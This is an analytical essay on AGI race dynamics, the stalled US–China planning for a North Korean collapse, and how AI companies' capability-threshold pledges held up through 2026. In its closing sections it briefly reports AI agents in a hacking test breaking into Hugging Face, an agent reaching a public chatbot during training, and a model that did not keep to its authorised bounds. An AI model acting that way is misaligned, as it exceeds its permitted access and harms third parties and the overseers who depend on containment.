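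RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate AGI development as a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and perceived risks such as losing control of an AI system, misuse and war. An agreement can affect both sides of the trade-off. Suppose that accelerating raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 10 units by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 2, but also raises the chance of a disaster from 10% to 15%. If the disaster would do 100 units of harm, expected harm rises by 5, so the developer should hold back. If an agreement would reduce the harm to 30, expected harm rises by only 1.5, and the developer should accelerate.

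In this example, the agreement raises the chance of a disaster from 10% to 15% but reduces the harm it would cause from 100 to 30, so the expected harm falls from 10 to 4.5. Hastening the event counts against an agreement but doesn't always outweigh its benefits. This calculation assumes that the emergency response works. If developers took more risks because they trusted it too much, and the harm remained 100, the expected harm would instead rise to 15.

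Rushing can also make the response less likely to work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A company racing to finish a new model before a freeze might postpone its tests until afterwards, and so not know what the model can do when it most needs to.

Some developers may instead hide their progress so that rivals overestimate the time left. This would delay the official response without delaying the jump in capability. It could also make a preventive attack more likely, because a rival that expects concealment will disregard low figures. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster but more transparent race might be safer because both sides would have similar expectations. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. An agreement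 that encouraged both rushing and hiding would be bad on either view.

A pause also tempts rivals to steal the leading country's best model, because it makes a successful theft more valuable. Suppose a rival steals the model and needs two months to put it to use. If the leader keeps working, it will be about two months ahead when the rival is ready. Each month it pauses shortens that lead by a month, so a two-month pause would eliminate it. Spies who know what triggers the pause can also prepare, since they know roughly when the leader will stop improving the model they want to steal.

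The leader can reduce this risk by protecting its models before agreeing to pause. It could store them on fewer computers and let fewer people copy them. The parties could also agree that a proven theft would end the pause for the victim. But without a reliable way to identify the thief, a leader that wanted to resume could report a theft that never happened.

### When a rival expects to lose the race

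A government that learns its rivals have planned for its defeat may act before it knows whether they intend to carry out the plan. One American think tank report was enough to cause alarm in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, describes its *Superpowers and AGI* as a framework for understanding how the US or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times focused on the report's discussion of stopping China from developing AGI first, including by attacking data centres. Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers* calls such talk indistinguishable from terrorism, and stresses that CNAS has close links to the US government and that the think tank's ideas could become policy.

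This was only a newspaper commenting on a think tank, and its outrage may have been partly for show. But if an unofficial report can provoke this response, a leaked agreement between the US and its allies on how to stop a Chinese lead would presumably do much more damage. Beijing might hide its data centres, speed up its research, or prepare its own attacks. Any of these steps would make American officials more worried about a sudden Chinese breakthrough. An agreement that included China would carry less of this risk, because China would know the terms and could object to them before signing.

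Even a fair agreement might make leaders take the danger more seriously, with mixed results. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a dilemma raised by RAND's research on preventive attacks. If experts tell leaders how powerful AI could become, the leaders may be more willing to attack a rival's project, but if experts keep quiet, they have to hope that powerful AI will create stability when it arrives. A treaty on intelligence explosions would rule out keeping quiet, because it would show every government that its signatories considered an explosion plausible, and roughly which signs to watch for.

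Experts still have reason to tell leaders about powerful AI, because leaders will probably hear about it anyway, and it is safer if they hear about a way to handle it at the same time. But a treaty that described the danger in detail and left the response vague could make an attack more tempting.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the US and China mathematically. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. The model then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest less stable.

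Repeated rounds often help rivals cooperate, but they help much less when one side might win permanently before the next round. The model can't be used to estimate how likely sabotage is in reality, because its conclusions depend on assumed payoffs. It does suggest that an agreement has to change those payoffs, for example by offering the side that is behind something it would lose if it attacked.

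RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game with human players about whether the United States or China would attack parts of the other's AI industry, for example with military force or cyberattacks, to secure a lead or keep its rival from reaching AGI first. RAND designed the game to examine when competitors might take such preventive action, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

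RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. This caution is sensible, because players who order a missile strike in a game don't have to live with the consequences. Breakwater's questions are still the right ones for testing a draft agreement. One group could play with the agreement, another without it, and a third could start with a leaked copy. If the third group attacked much earlier, the drafters would have some evidence that secrecy was too dangerous. They would need to repeat the game many times, since one unusually aggressive player could change the outcome.

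Governments can also make an attack less tempting without agreeing on anything. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the US make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race.

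In the break-even test, resilience reduces H, the loss if nobody manages the event. An agreement then has less loss to prevent, so one with a high risk of leaking might no longer be worth signing. Some resilience measures, such as moving data centres underground, cause suspicion because a rival may wonder what goes on inside. Others are easier to explain. Aster could give gas masks to the towns near Corran's depot and tell everyone, including Corran's ruler, that it was worried about an accident. The masks would give Aster less reason to rush to the depot at the first rumour of a coup, though they wouldn't keep Aster's and Brill's armies apart.

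## The attempt to agree on a collapse of North Korea

North Korea is the real country that most resembles Corran. It has nuclear and chemical weapons, and it lies between China and South Korea, where the US keeps troops. China, South Korea and the US might all send in soldiers if the North Korean state collapsed. American officials have tried for years to discuss such a collapse with China. As far as the public record shows, they have told Beijing what they would do, but the two governments have never reached an agreement.

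### How the armies could collide

Aum (2017), who had advised four US defense secretaries on North Korea, wrote *North Korea and the Need for a US-ROK-PRC Dialogue* for the US Institute of Peace. The report cites an estimate that North Korea had enough material for 13 to 30 nuclear weapons by the end of 2016. It also had an estimated 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Securing 200 weapons sites would take at least 3,000 to 10,000 people if almost nobody resisted, and an estimated 120,000 to 800,000, including combat troops, if there were serious resistance. They would have to move quickly, before soldiers or local people stole the material.

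China is much closer to the main sites. The nuclear complex at Yongbyon is about 110 kilometres from the Chinese border, and the nuclear test site is about 90. China could rapidly mobilise around 250,000 troops, and it would also worry about refugees. Estimates of the number of North Koreans in northeast China during the 1990s famine range from 10,000 to 400,000, and some experts think a collapse could send millions. To contain them, China might occupy a strip of North Korea 50 to 100 kilometres deep. At its widest, this strip would include the test site and end about 10 kilometres short of Yongbyon, where American specialists might be landing.

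Aum expects that if one side went in, the other would probably follow. South Korea might fear that China was installing a new regime, and China might fear American troops on its border. The second fear has a precedent in the Korean War. In October 1950, American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the original line between the two Koreas, and advanced towards China, which entered the war that month.

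In principle, the three countries could divide the work quite well.

| Country | What it could contribute | Main limitation | Outcome it would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large forces near the nuclear sites, and the legal right to hold nuclear weapons | Uncertain ability to dismantle them | A friendly state on its border |
| United States | The most experience in dismantling weapons programmes | Few specialists, and slow to assemble them | No loose weapons, and a unified Korea without nuclear arms |
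| South Korea | Ground troops who speak Korean | No right to hold nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unification under Seoul |

They disagree about the outcome, though, and this has been much harder to plan around than a shortage of specialists.

### The plan that Washington and Seoul made

The US and South Korea first had to agree with each other. Daniel Sneider, a lecturer at Stanford, traces their plan for a collapse to a broad agreement in 1997 (Asia Times, 2020). North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, had died three years earlier, a famine had followed, and the country had already caused one nuclear crisis. The agreement became a concept plan called CONPLAN 5029, which *Korea, US Create Joint Action Plan in Case of Regime Collapse* (Na, 2009) dates to 1999. The two armies may have needed the time in between to write it.

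A concept plan leaves open which troops will go where and who will command them. The US wanted an operational plan, OPLAN 5029, to settle both, with an American general in charge. South Korea's National Security Council stopped work on it in January 2005, saying that parts of the plan could limit South Korea's sovereignty (Dawn, 2005). South Korean forces come under American command only in wartime, and a collapse in the North might not count as a war. According to Na, Seoul also feared that American forces might act alone and set off a full-scale war.

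The talks resumed after a conservative government took office in Seoul in 2008. On 1 November 2009, a senior South Korean defence official, speaking anonymously, said the two countries now had a joint plan. It covered civil war, the loss of control over weapons, a mass flight of refugees, the kidnapping of South Koreans, and natural disasters. South Korea would take the lead "in consideration of neighboring countries", presumably China above all, and the US would remove the nuclear weapons.

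North Korea could read this in the newspapers. *NK Regards OPLAN 5029 as Declaration of Warfare* (Lee, 2009) reports that within a week a North Korean journal had called the plan an unforgivable provocation.

The text is still secret, and not everyone who has seen it thinks it would work. Chun Yung-woo, who became South Korea's national security adviser in 2010, told Sneider that he found it "unrealistic" about international law and North Korea's internal politics. By 2020 he considered it dead, because South Korean President Moon Jae-in's government wanted reconciliation with the North. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, said Moon's government saw planning for a collapse as a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that the planning itself could hasten a collapse.

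Two close allies therefore took about twelve years to get from a broad agreement to a joint plan, and a new government in Seoul could still set it aside. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so China would have good reason to wonder how long any promise from Seoul would last.

### The case for secret talks with China

Paal made his proposal two days after North Korea announced Kim Jong Il's death in December 2011. Under it, the American president would privately suggest to his Chinese counterpart that trusted envoys meet in secret. The Americans could begin by assuring China that any forces they sent to secure nuclear sites would not stay, and that Washington had no plans to station troops above the 38th parallel if South Korea absorbed the North. They would then ask for China's reaction or a counterproposal.

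Starting with an assurance was sensible because the Chinese envoys could listen without committing to anything. Paal had less evidence that they would come. He pointed to a phone call that week between the American secretary of state and the Chinese foreign minister about North Korea, but the two would probably have spoken after the death of a nuclear-armed dictator whether or not China was ready to plan for a collapse.

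Paal's talks would also have left out South Korea, even though they concerned its future. Aum would include South Korea, partly so that it would not fear that the US and China were settling matters without it. He recommends regular talks between private experts from the three countries, perhaps with officials attending unofficially. As of 2017, the US and China had held only occasional unofficial discussions, and none had included South Korea.

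The participants would explain what outcome each country wanted and divide up the work. At every meeting they would play through an imaginary collapse, and any clash or misunderstanding would become a topic for the next meeting. Aum advises them not to argue about how likely a collapse is, since they can plan for one without agreeing on the odds. But he also warns that nobody knows what would cause either side to intervene, and his list of topics leaves that question out. If the two sides haven't agreed on what counts as a collapse, the Chinese might decide that the state had fallen while the Americans still thought they were watching a coup.

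Both proposals assume that the three governments have enough interests in common. All three would want to avoid an accidental war and keep nuclear weapons away from thieves. But the governments can't entirely separate securing weapons from controlling territory. Yongbyon lies between Pyongyang and the Chinese border, so the army that secured it would also control territory that mattered to whoever governed North Korea next.

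### China's reasons to refuse

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2014 that this contest over the next government was the main reason China kept refusing to talk. China shared the aim of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but expected Washington and Seoul to go on to unify the country. It thought a unified Korea would probably side with the US, even if no American soldiers were stationed in the north. China would then lose a buffer and a source of leverage over the US and South Korea.

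If this is right, Paal's assurance about the 38th parallel offers China less than it seems to. It deals with where American troops would be, but China also cares about whose ally Korea would become.

The centre thinks China would probably cooperate with the other two if they wanted only to secure the weapons. An example with invented numbers shows why this condition matters. Suppose that a clash with American troops would harm China by 50 units, and that agreeing who secures which site would cut the chance of a clash after a collapse from 40% to 10%. That reduction is worth 15 units to China. Suppose also that China values a friendly North Korea at 100 units. If the agreement makes unification under Seoul 20 percentage points more likely, China loses 20 units, more than the 15 it gains, and should refuse. If the agreement adds only 5 points, China loses 5 units and comes out 10 ahead.

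An agreement therefore has a better chance if it barely affects who will govern the North. The Stimson Center instead advises discussing the three countries' final aims first, because it expects talks about operational details to achieve nothing. A frank discussion of aims might reveal a compromise, but it might also confirm that there isn't one. The participants would then have no reason to discuss the operational details, which are most likely to help all three.

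China may also care less about choosing the next government than the Stimson Center believes. Chun told Sneider that China would leave the North Koreans to settle a succession themselves, because it had no practical way to decide the result, and would concentrate on refugees. If he is right, a narrow agreement would be easier to reach. But Chun was thinking of a power struggle inside a surviving state, and China might behave very differently if South Korean troops were already advancing north.

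Beijing's other main objection is that the talks would leak. *A Tillerson Slip Offers a Peek Into Secret Planning on North Korea*, a December 2017 New York Times article on WRAL, cites former American officials who had tried to start the talks. They said the Chinese feared that a leak would make them appear to be conspiring with the US over North Korea's collapse, and that they would lose their remaining leverage over Kim Jong Un. The Stimson Center adds that China already thought it dishonourable to discuss an ally's fate behind its back. Chinese officials also suspected that some people in Seoul would leak the talks on purpose to turn North Korea against China.

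They had grounds for this. The South Korean press had reported OPLAN 5029 as soon as it was ready. In 2010, WikiLeaks released American diplomatic cables, one of which recounted a lunch with a South Korean official. He predicted that the North would collapse two to three years after Kim Jong Il's death, and described commercial opportunities that might make China more comfortable with unification. Paal acknowledged that the leak had made China more nervous about talking.

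China would suffer from a leak immediately, but it would benefit from an agreement only if North Korea collapsed. In the example, the narrow agreement is worth 10 units to China after a collapse. Suppose the talks have a 20% chance of leaking, and China would lose 10 units of influence in Pyongyang if they did. Its expected loss from talking is then 2 units, so talks are worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of a collapse is above 20%. This fits the Stimson Center's observation that China's willingness to talk depends on how imminent a collapse seems. In 2014, Chinese experts were much more concerned about another nuclear test than about a collapse. But a government that waits until a collapse looks likely will have little time to negotiate, and a leak at that point could do far more damage.

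### The Chinese plans published in 2014

In May 2014 the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported on what it said were Chinese military documents about a North Korean collapse. In their scenario, "foreign forces" brought down the regime and refugees fled towards China. The Stimson Center mentions a report from around the same time that quoted Chinese plans for special camps to detain North Korean leaders, but doubts that anyone had authenticated the plans.

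*Of Course China Has a Plan for North Korea Collapse* (Rauhala, 2014) gives several reasons to treat the documents with caution. Kyodo did not publish them online or name the Chinese military source who had reportedly vouched for them, and nobody had independently verified them. They seemed consistent with Chinese policy and might well have been real. But armies routinely plan for events they don't expect, and some newspapers still treated the documents as a sign that the regime was about to fall. A historian who had just visited several towns along the border saw no sign that China was preparing for an exodus.

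Even if the documents were real, they were China's own plans and did not show an agreement with anyone. China could also explain them much more easily than a meeting with the Americans. Any army may plan for a crisis in a neighboring country, but North Korea would want to know why its ally had compared plans with its enemy.

### Tillerson's assurance

On 12 December 2017, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the US had talked with China about securing North Korea's nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. He said that if American troops had to cross into the North, they would go back south of the 38th parallel when conditions allowed. "That is our commitment we made to them," he said, according to Pennington (2017), in *Tillerson says U.S. open to possible talks with North Korea*. This appeared to be the first time an administration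 official had publicly acknowledged such discussions.

Tillerson's remark surprised his colleagues in the White House and the Pentagon, although he was reading from note cards. A senior official involved in the planning would not confirm that the conversations had taken place. Steven Goldstein, the State Department's under secretary for public affairs, insisted that the remark was deliberate and that Tillerson had said the same in meetings with the Chinese. Goldstein added that Tillerson would like American and Chinese military leaders to develop a plan for the weapons, which suggests they didn't yet have one. WRAL found no indication that China had responded or that military officials had met, although Beijing would almost certainly have kept such a meeting secret.

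The assurance was close to what Paal had recommended six years earlier. It was weak because it set no date for leaving, and Washington would presumably decide when conditions allowed it. Aster, by comparison, promised to leave Corran within 90 days. The line was also imprecise, because the border between the two Koreas no longer follows the 38th parallel. Read literally, the assurance would let American troops stay in a small part of North Korea and require them to leave part of South Korea.

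Tillerson's promise also covered only American troops, but South Korean troops would lead the operation under OPLAN 5029. If they stayed, China might still face the unified, pro-American Korea it wanted to prevent. If they left too, Seoul would give up its best chance of unification because of a promise Washington had made to Beijing.

China also had reason to doubt that Tillerson spoke for the president. Donald Trump had said in October 2017 that Tillerson was wasting his time trying to negotiate with North Korea, and dismissed him in March 2018. David Straub, a former State Department official, later told Sneider that OPLAN 5029 was basically irrelevant as long as Trump was in charge, because nobody knew what he would do. Tillerson's assurance also depended on Trump, so it was no more certain than the plan.

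In the same speech, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Tillerson's Takes on US Foreign Policy*, Tillerson said that cooperation with China became possible once the two sides understood that "our policies were identical". He probably meant the shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center had accepted that China genuinely shared this goal but still expected it to refuse, because it disagreed with the United States about what should happen next.

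By making the assurance public, Tillerson made it more embarrassing for the US to break. But he also revealed that China had discussed the collapse of its ally, a disclosure Beijing had feared all along. That would have given Chinese officials another reason to refuse further talks.

### Whether anything was ever agreed

Many South Korean experts believe that the US and China have a secret plan for a collapse of North Korea. The China scholar Lee Seong-hyon wrote in *Plan on NK contingency?* that there was no evidence of one. His article appeared in May 2020, after rumours about Kim Jong Un's health had revived the subject. Lee traces the belief partly to a 2009 meeting at a Beijing research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, which the South Korean press reported as the first US-China consultation on a collapse. He checked with one of the Americans who had attended and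 found that the meeting had been different from the reports.

He is also sceptical about the 2013 summit in California, where Barack Obama and Xi Jinping appeared to agree to cooperate on North Korea's nuclear programme. Officials had prepared that result before the leaders met. Agreeing that North Korea should give up its weapons also does not settle which army would go to the nuclear site at Yongbyon if the state collapsed.

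The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that there was no deal. The Kennedys' promise about the missiles in Turkey stayed secret for years, and Paal ended his proposal by hoping that nobody would hear about the talks. But there is also some evidence against a deal. Former American officials described years of Chinese refusals, and Goldstein spoke of a joint plan as something Tillerson still wanted. Most likely, Washington gave China an assurance and China listened without promising anything in return.

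In a discussion hosted by Cronin (2020), *Transcript*, David Maxwell, a retired US Special Forces colonel, said that participants in the unofficial talks had proposed a joint coordination centre for China, South Korea and the US. Their officers could use it to warn each other about troop movements during an emergency. Maxwell also thought that China would want a UN mandate and an invitation from somebody in North Korea before it intervened, unless something such as a nuclear accident directly affected China. Lee, another panellist, agreed that China would probably react to events and seek international approval.

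An invitation from North Korea's government would help to justify an intervention, but after a collapse, perhaps no one would have clear authority to issue one. Two rival generals could each claim to lead the government and invite a different foreign army.

### Developments since 2024

Russia has made this problem harder by signing a treaty with North Korea in June 2024, which came into force that December. Under Article 4, if an armed invasion puts one of them in a state of war, the other must immediately provide military and other assistance. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961.

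Russia's treaty with North Korea covers an invasion, not a collapse, but a collapse could easily lead to an invasion. If American specialists landed at Yongbyon, a surviving North Korean general could call it an invasion and ask Moscow for help. Russia could not send an army as easily as China could, because its border with North Korea is short. Even so, an agreement between Washington, Seoul and Beijing would no longer include every government with a reason to intervene.

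The treaty probably also makes a leak more damaging for China. If Kim Jong Un felt betrayed by Beijing, he could now turn to Moscow, which owes him for the troops he sent to fight Ukraine. China has meanwhile been courting Kim, who stood beside Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025.

In *Strategic Calculations of North Korea, China, and Russia*, Sang-kyu Lee notes growing concern about simultaneous crises in Korea and the Taiwan Strait. If both happened, American and Chinese commanders would have to coordinate in North Korea while preparing to fight each other near Taiwan.

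Klingner (2025), in *Divergent Priorities in Dangerous Times*, thinks the US-South Korean alliance may be facing its greatest challenge yet, as Washington has become more willing to force Seoul to conform to American priorities. The allies still plan together, and in February 2026 Yang, in *South Korea-U.S. Combined Drills See Evolving "OPLAN*, listed OPLAN 5029 among their plans. They are also preparing to give Seoul wartime command of its own forces, which would settle part of the quarrel that stopped OPLAN 5029 in 2005. No agreement with China has become public.

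### What an assurance can do without an agreement

Aum recommends what he calls unilateral transparency, in which one side explains its intentions even if the other says nothing. The US could tell China that it wants to keep as few troops as possible above the 38th parallel and leave the Chinese border where it is. This avoids much of what stopped the talks, because China doesn't have to make a promise or reveal its own plans. If the conversation became public, China could say it had only listened.

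But the assurance has to be convincing enough to change what China does. Suppose that rushing troops into North Korea would do China 20 units of harm, and that a permanent American force near its border would do 50. If rushing in would certainly keep the Americans out, China should do it whenever it thinks they are more than 40% likely to stay otherwise. An assurance that lowers China's estimate from 60% to 45% would not change its decision, but one that lowers it to 35% would.

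Washington could make its assurance more convincing by setting a deadline for leaving and a limit on troop numbers. It could also ask South Korea to say publicly that it would not invite American forces to stay in the north. That would be easier for Seoul than promising to withdraw its own troops, and it would address part of China's objection, though not its fear of a unified Korea allied to the US.

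Even after a fully convincing assurance, the Americans would not know what China planned to do. Their specialists could arrive at Yongbyon to find Chinese soldiers already there, and neither side's officers would know who was supposed to stop. To prevent that, China has to share some information too. It might find this easier if the talks were not about North Korea, because it would not have to admit that it expected its ally to fall. In late November 2017, American and Chinese generals met to discuss how their armed forces might communicate in a crisis, and US officials said that the talks did not centre on North Korea. Such talks could lead to a coordination centre for any emergency in the region, to which China could send officers.

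## How AI companies' threshold pledges have held

AI companies provide better evidence of whether advance promises last than the North Korea case, in which the US and China never exchanged any. Since 2018, several companies have said what they would do once AI reached a certain level of capability, and by 2026 some of their models were close to those levels or had passed them.

Most of these pledges are one-sided, but like Brill, the companies made demanding promises before they knew how much they would want to get out of them.

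### Promises about AGI and its profits

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

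The Charter names nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was ahead and deserved its help. It would also have to keep its promise after falling behind, when its investors would want it to catch up, whereas Brill would be tempted to break its promise after becoming stronger. No rival gave anything in return for the pledge, so none could insist that OpenAI step aside.

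OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, says the promise survived the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But according to Euronews (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April left the promise out. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that no one should have, a view that is hard to reconcile with helping a rival build it first. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise.

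OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause, which a court could have enforced, that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the companies' attempts to define what would count as AGI. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a commercial contract. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly said that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

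Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that was far from AGI. Judging whether the "able to earn" test is met also requires a profit forecast. The panel improved Microsoft's position, because OpenAI could no longer cut it off just by announcing that it had reached AGI.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

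Neither company broke the contract. They replaced an event they would probably have fought over with dates that nobody can dispute, which made sense for both. But anyone who had hoped the clause would keep AGI out of Microsoft's hands had no say in the change, because the parties to an agreement can amend it to remove protections for outsiders.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a sizeable fraction of the world's output. No company has ever made profits close to that large. For example, a company that pledged 20% of its annual profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, would owe $100 billion if it made $1.7 trillion in profit. Auditors could check whether profits had passed the threshold, and the pledge would cost almost nothing while such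 profits were remote.

No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause, so nobody knows whether a company would keep to it. OpenAI's early cap on its investors' returns was a similar idea, and the company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy built on if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky made the general case for such commitments, which spare a company expensive precautions against a danger that may never appear.

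Anthropic (2026) promised that if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, it would respond with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, the original wording quoted by PC Gamer "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic would judge for itself whether a model had reached a threshold.

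Anthropic kept its pledge the first time it mattered. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It could not be certain its models had crossed the threshold, but it acted as if they had. It says the costs were reasonable. The policy also spread, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

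Another threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, held up less well. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

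Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version keeps the higher threshold, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, but drops the entry-level threshold and the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone, since RAND considers its own strictest standard for protecting models "currently not possible".

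Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that originally let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version broadened this to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower because of competitors, and it now starts from a lower one that it promises to raise in certain situations.

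| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match their safeguards, and delay until it can |
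| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close, and their safeguards are weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the usual situation. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The policy commits Anthropic to the most when it has a clear lead or trustworthy rivals, and to the least in a close race.

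Later versions slightly strengthened outside oversight. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which had never been in doubt. Competitors cannot rely on a pause that is optional.

### OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking

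OpenAI first published its own if-then policy in December 2023, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a later version. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches Critical, the highest level for hacking, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI promised adequate safeguards both during development and before release.

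*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required this slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that no leading developer had slowed down before because of what its own AI could do.

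OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released the model soon afterwards but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

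OpenAI kept this pledge, and it acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough, while it had a valuable product waiting for release. The threshold also gave no warning of that summer's most serious incident, in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical.

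### Which pauses a pledge required

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and Anthropic delayed some of its own. An earlier pledge clearly required only one of these pauses.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | Main reason | Did an earlier pledge require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | No |
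| Summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | No |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both of the above | Partly |
| September | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | Further incidents | No |
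| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety standards | Unclear |
| November to January | First stage of training for Anthropic's next model | A higher standard of safety | No |

The distinction isn't always clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer's slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra, but *Path to Astra* later linked the two-week pause to the attack alone.

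InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The pause was unrelated to a capability threshold.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear example of a pledge holding. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI had tightened those standards since July, so any pledge that kept the model from the public may have been only a few months old.

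On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, but under the new policy, meeting the threshold calls for security projects, monitoring and reports, not a delay.

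Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but they evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

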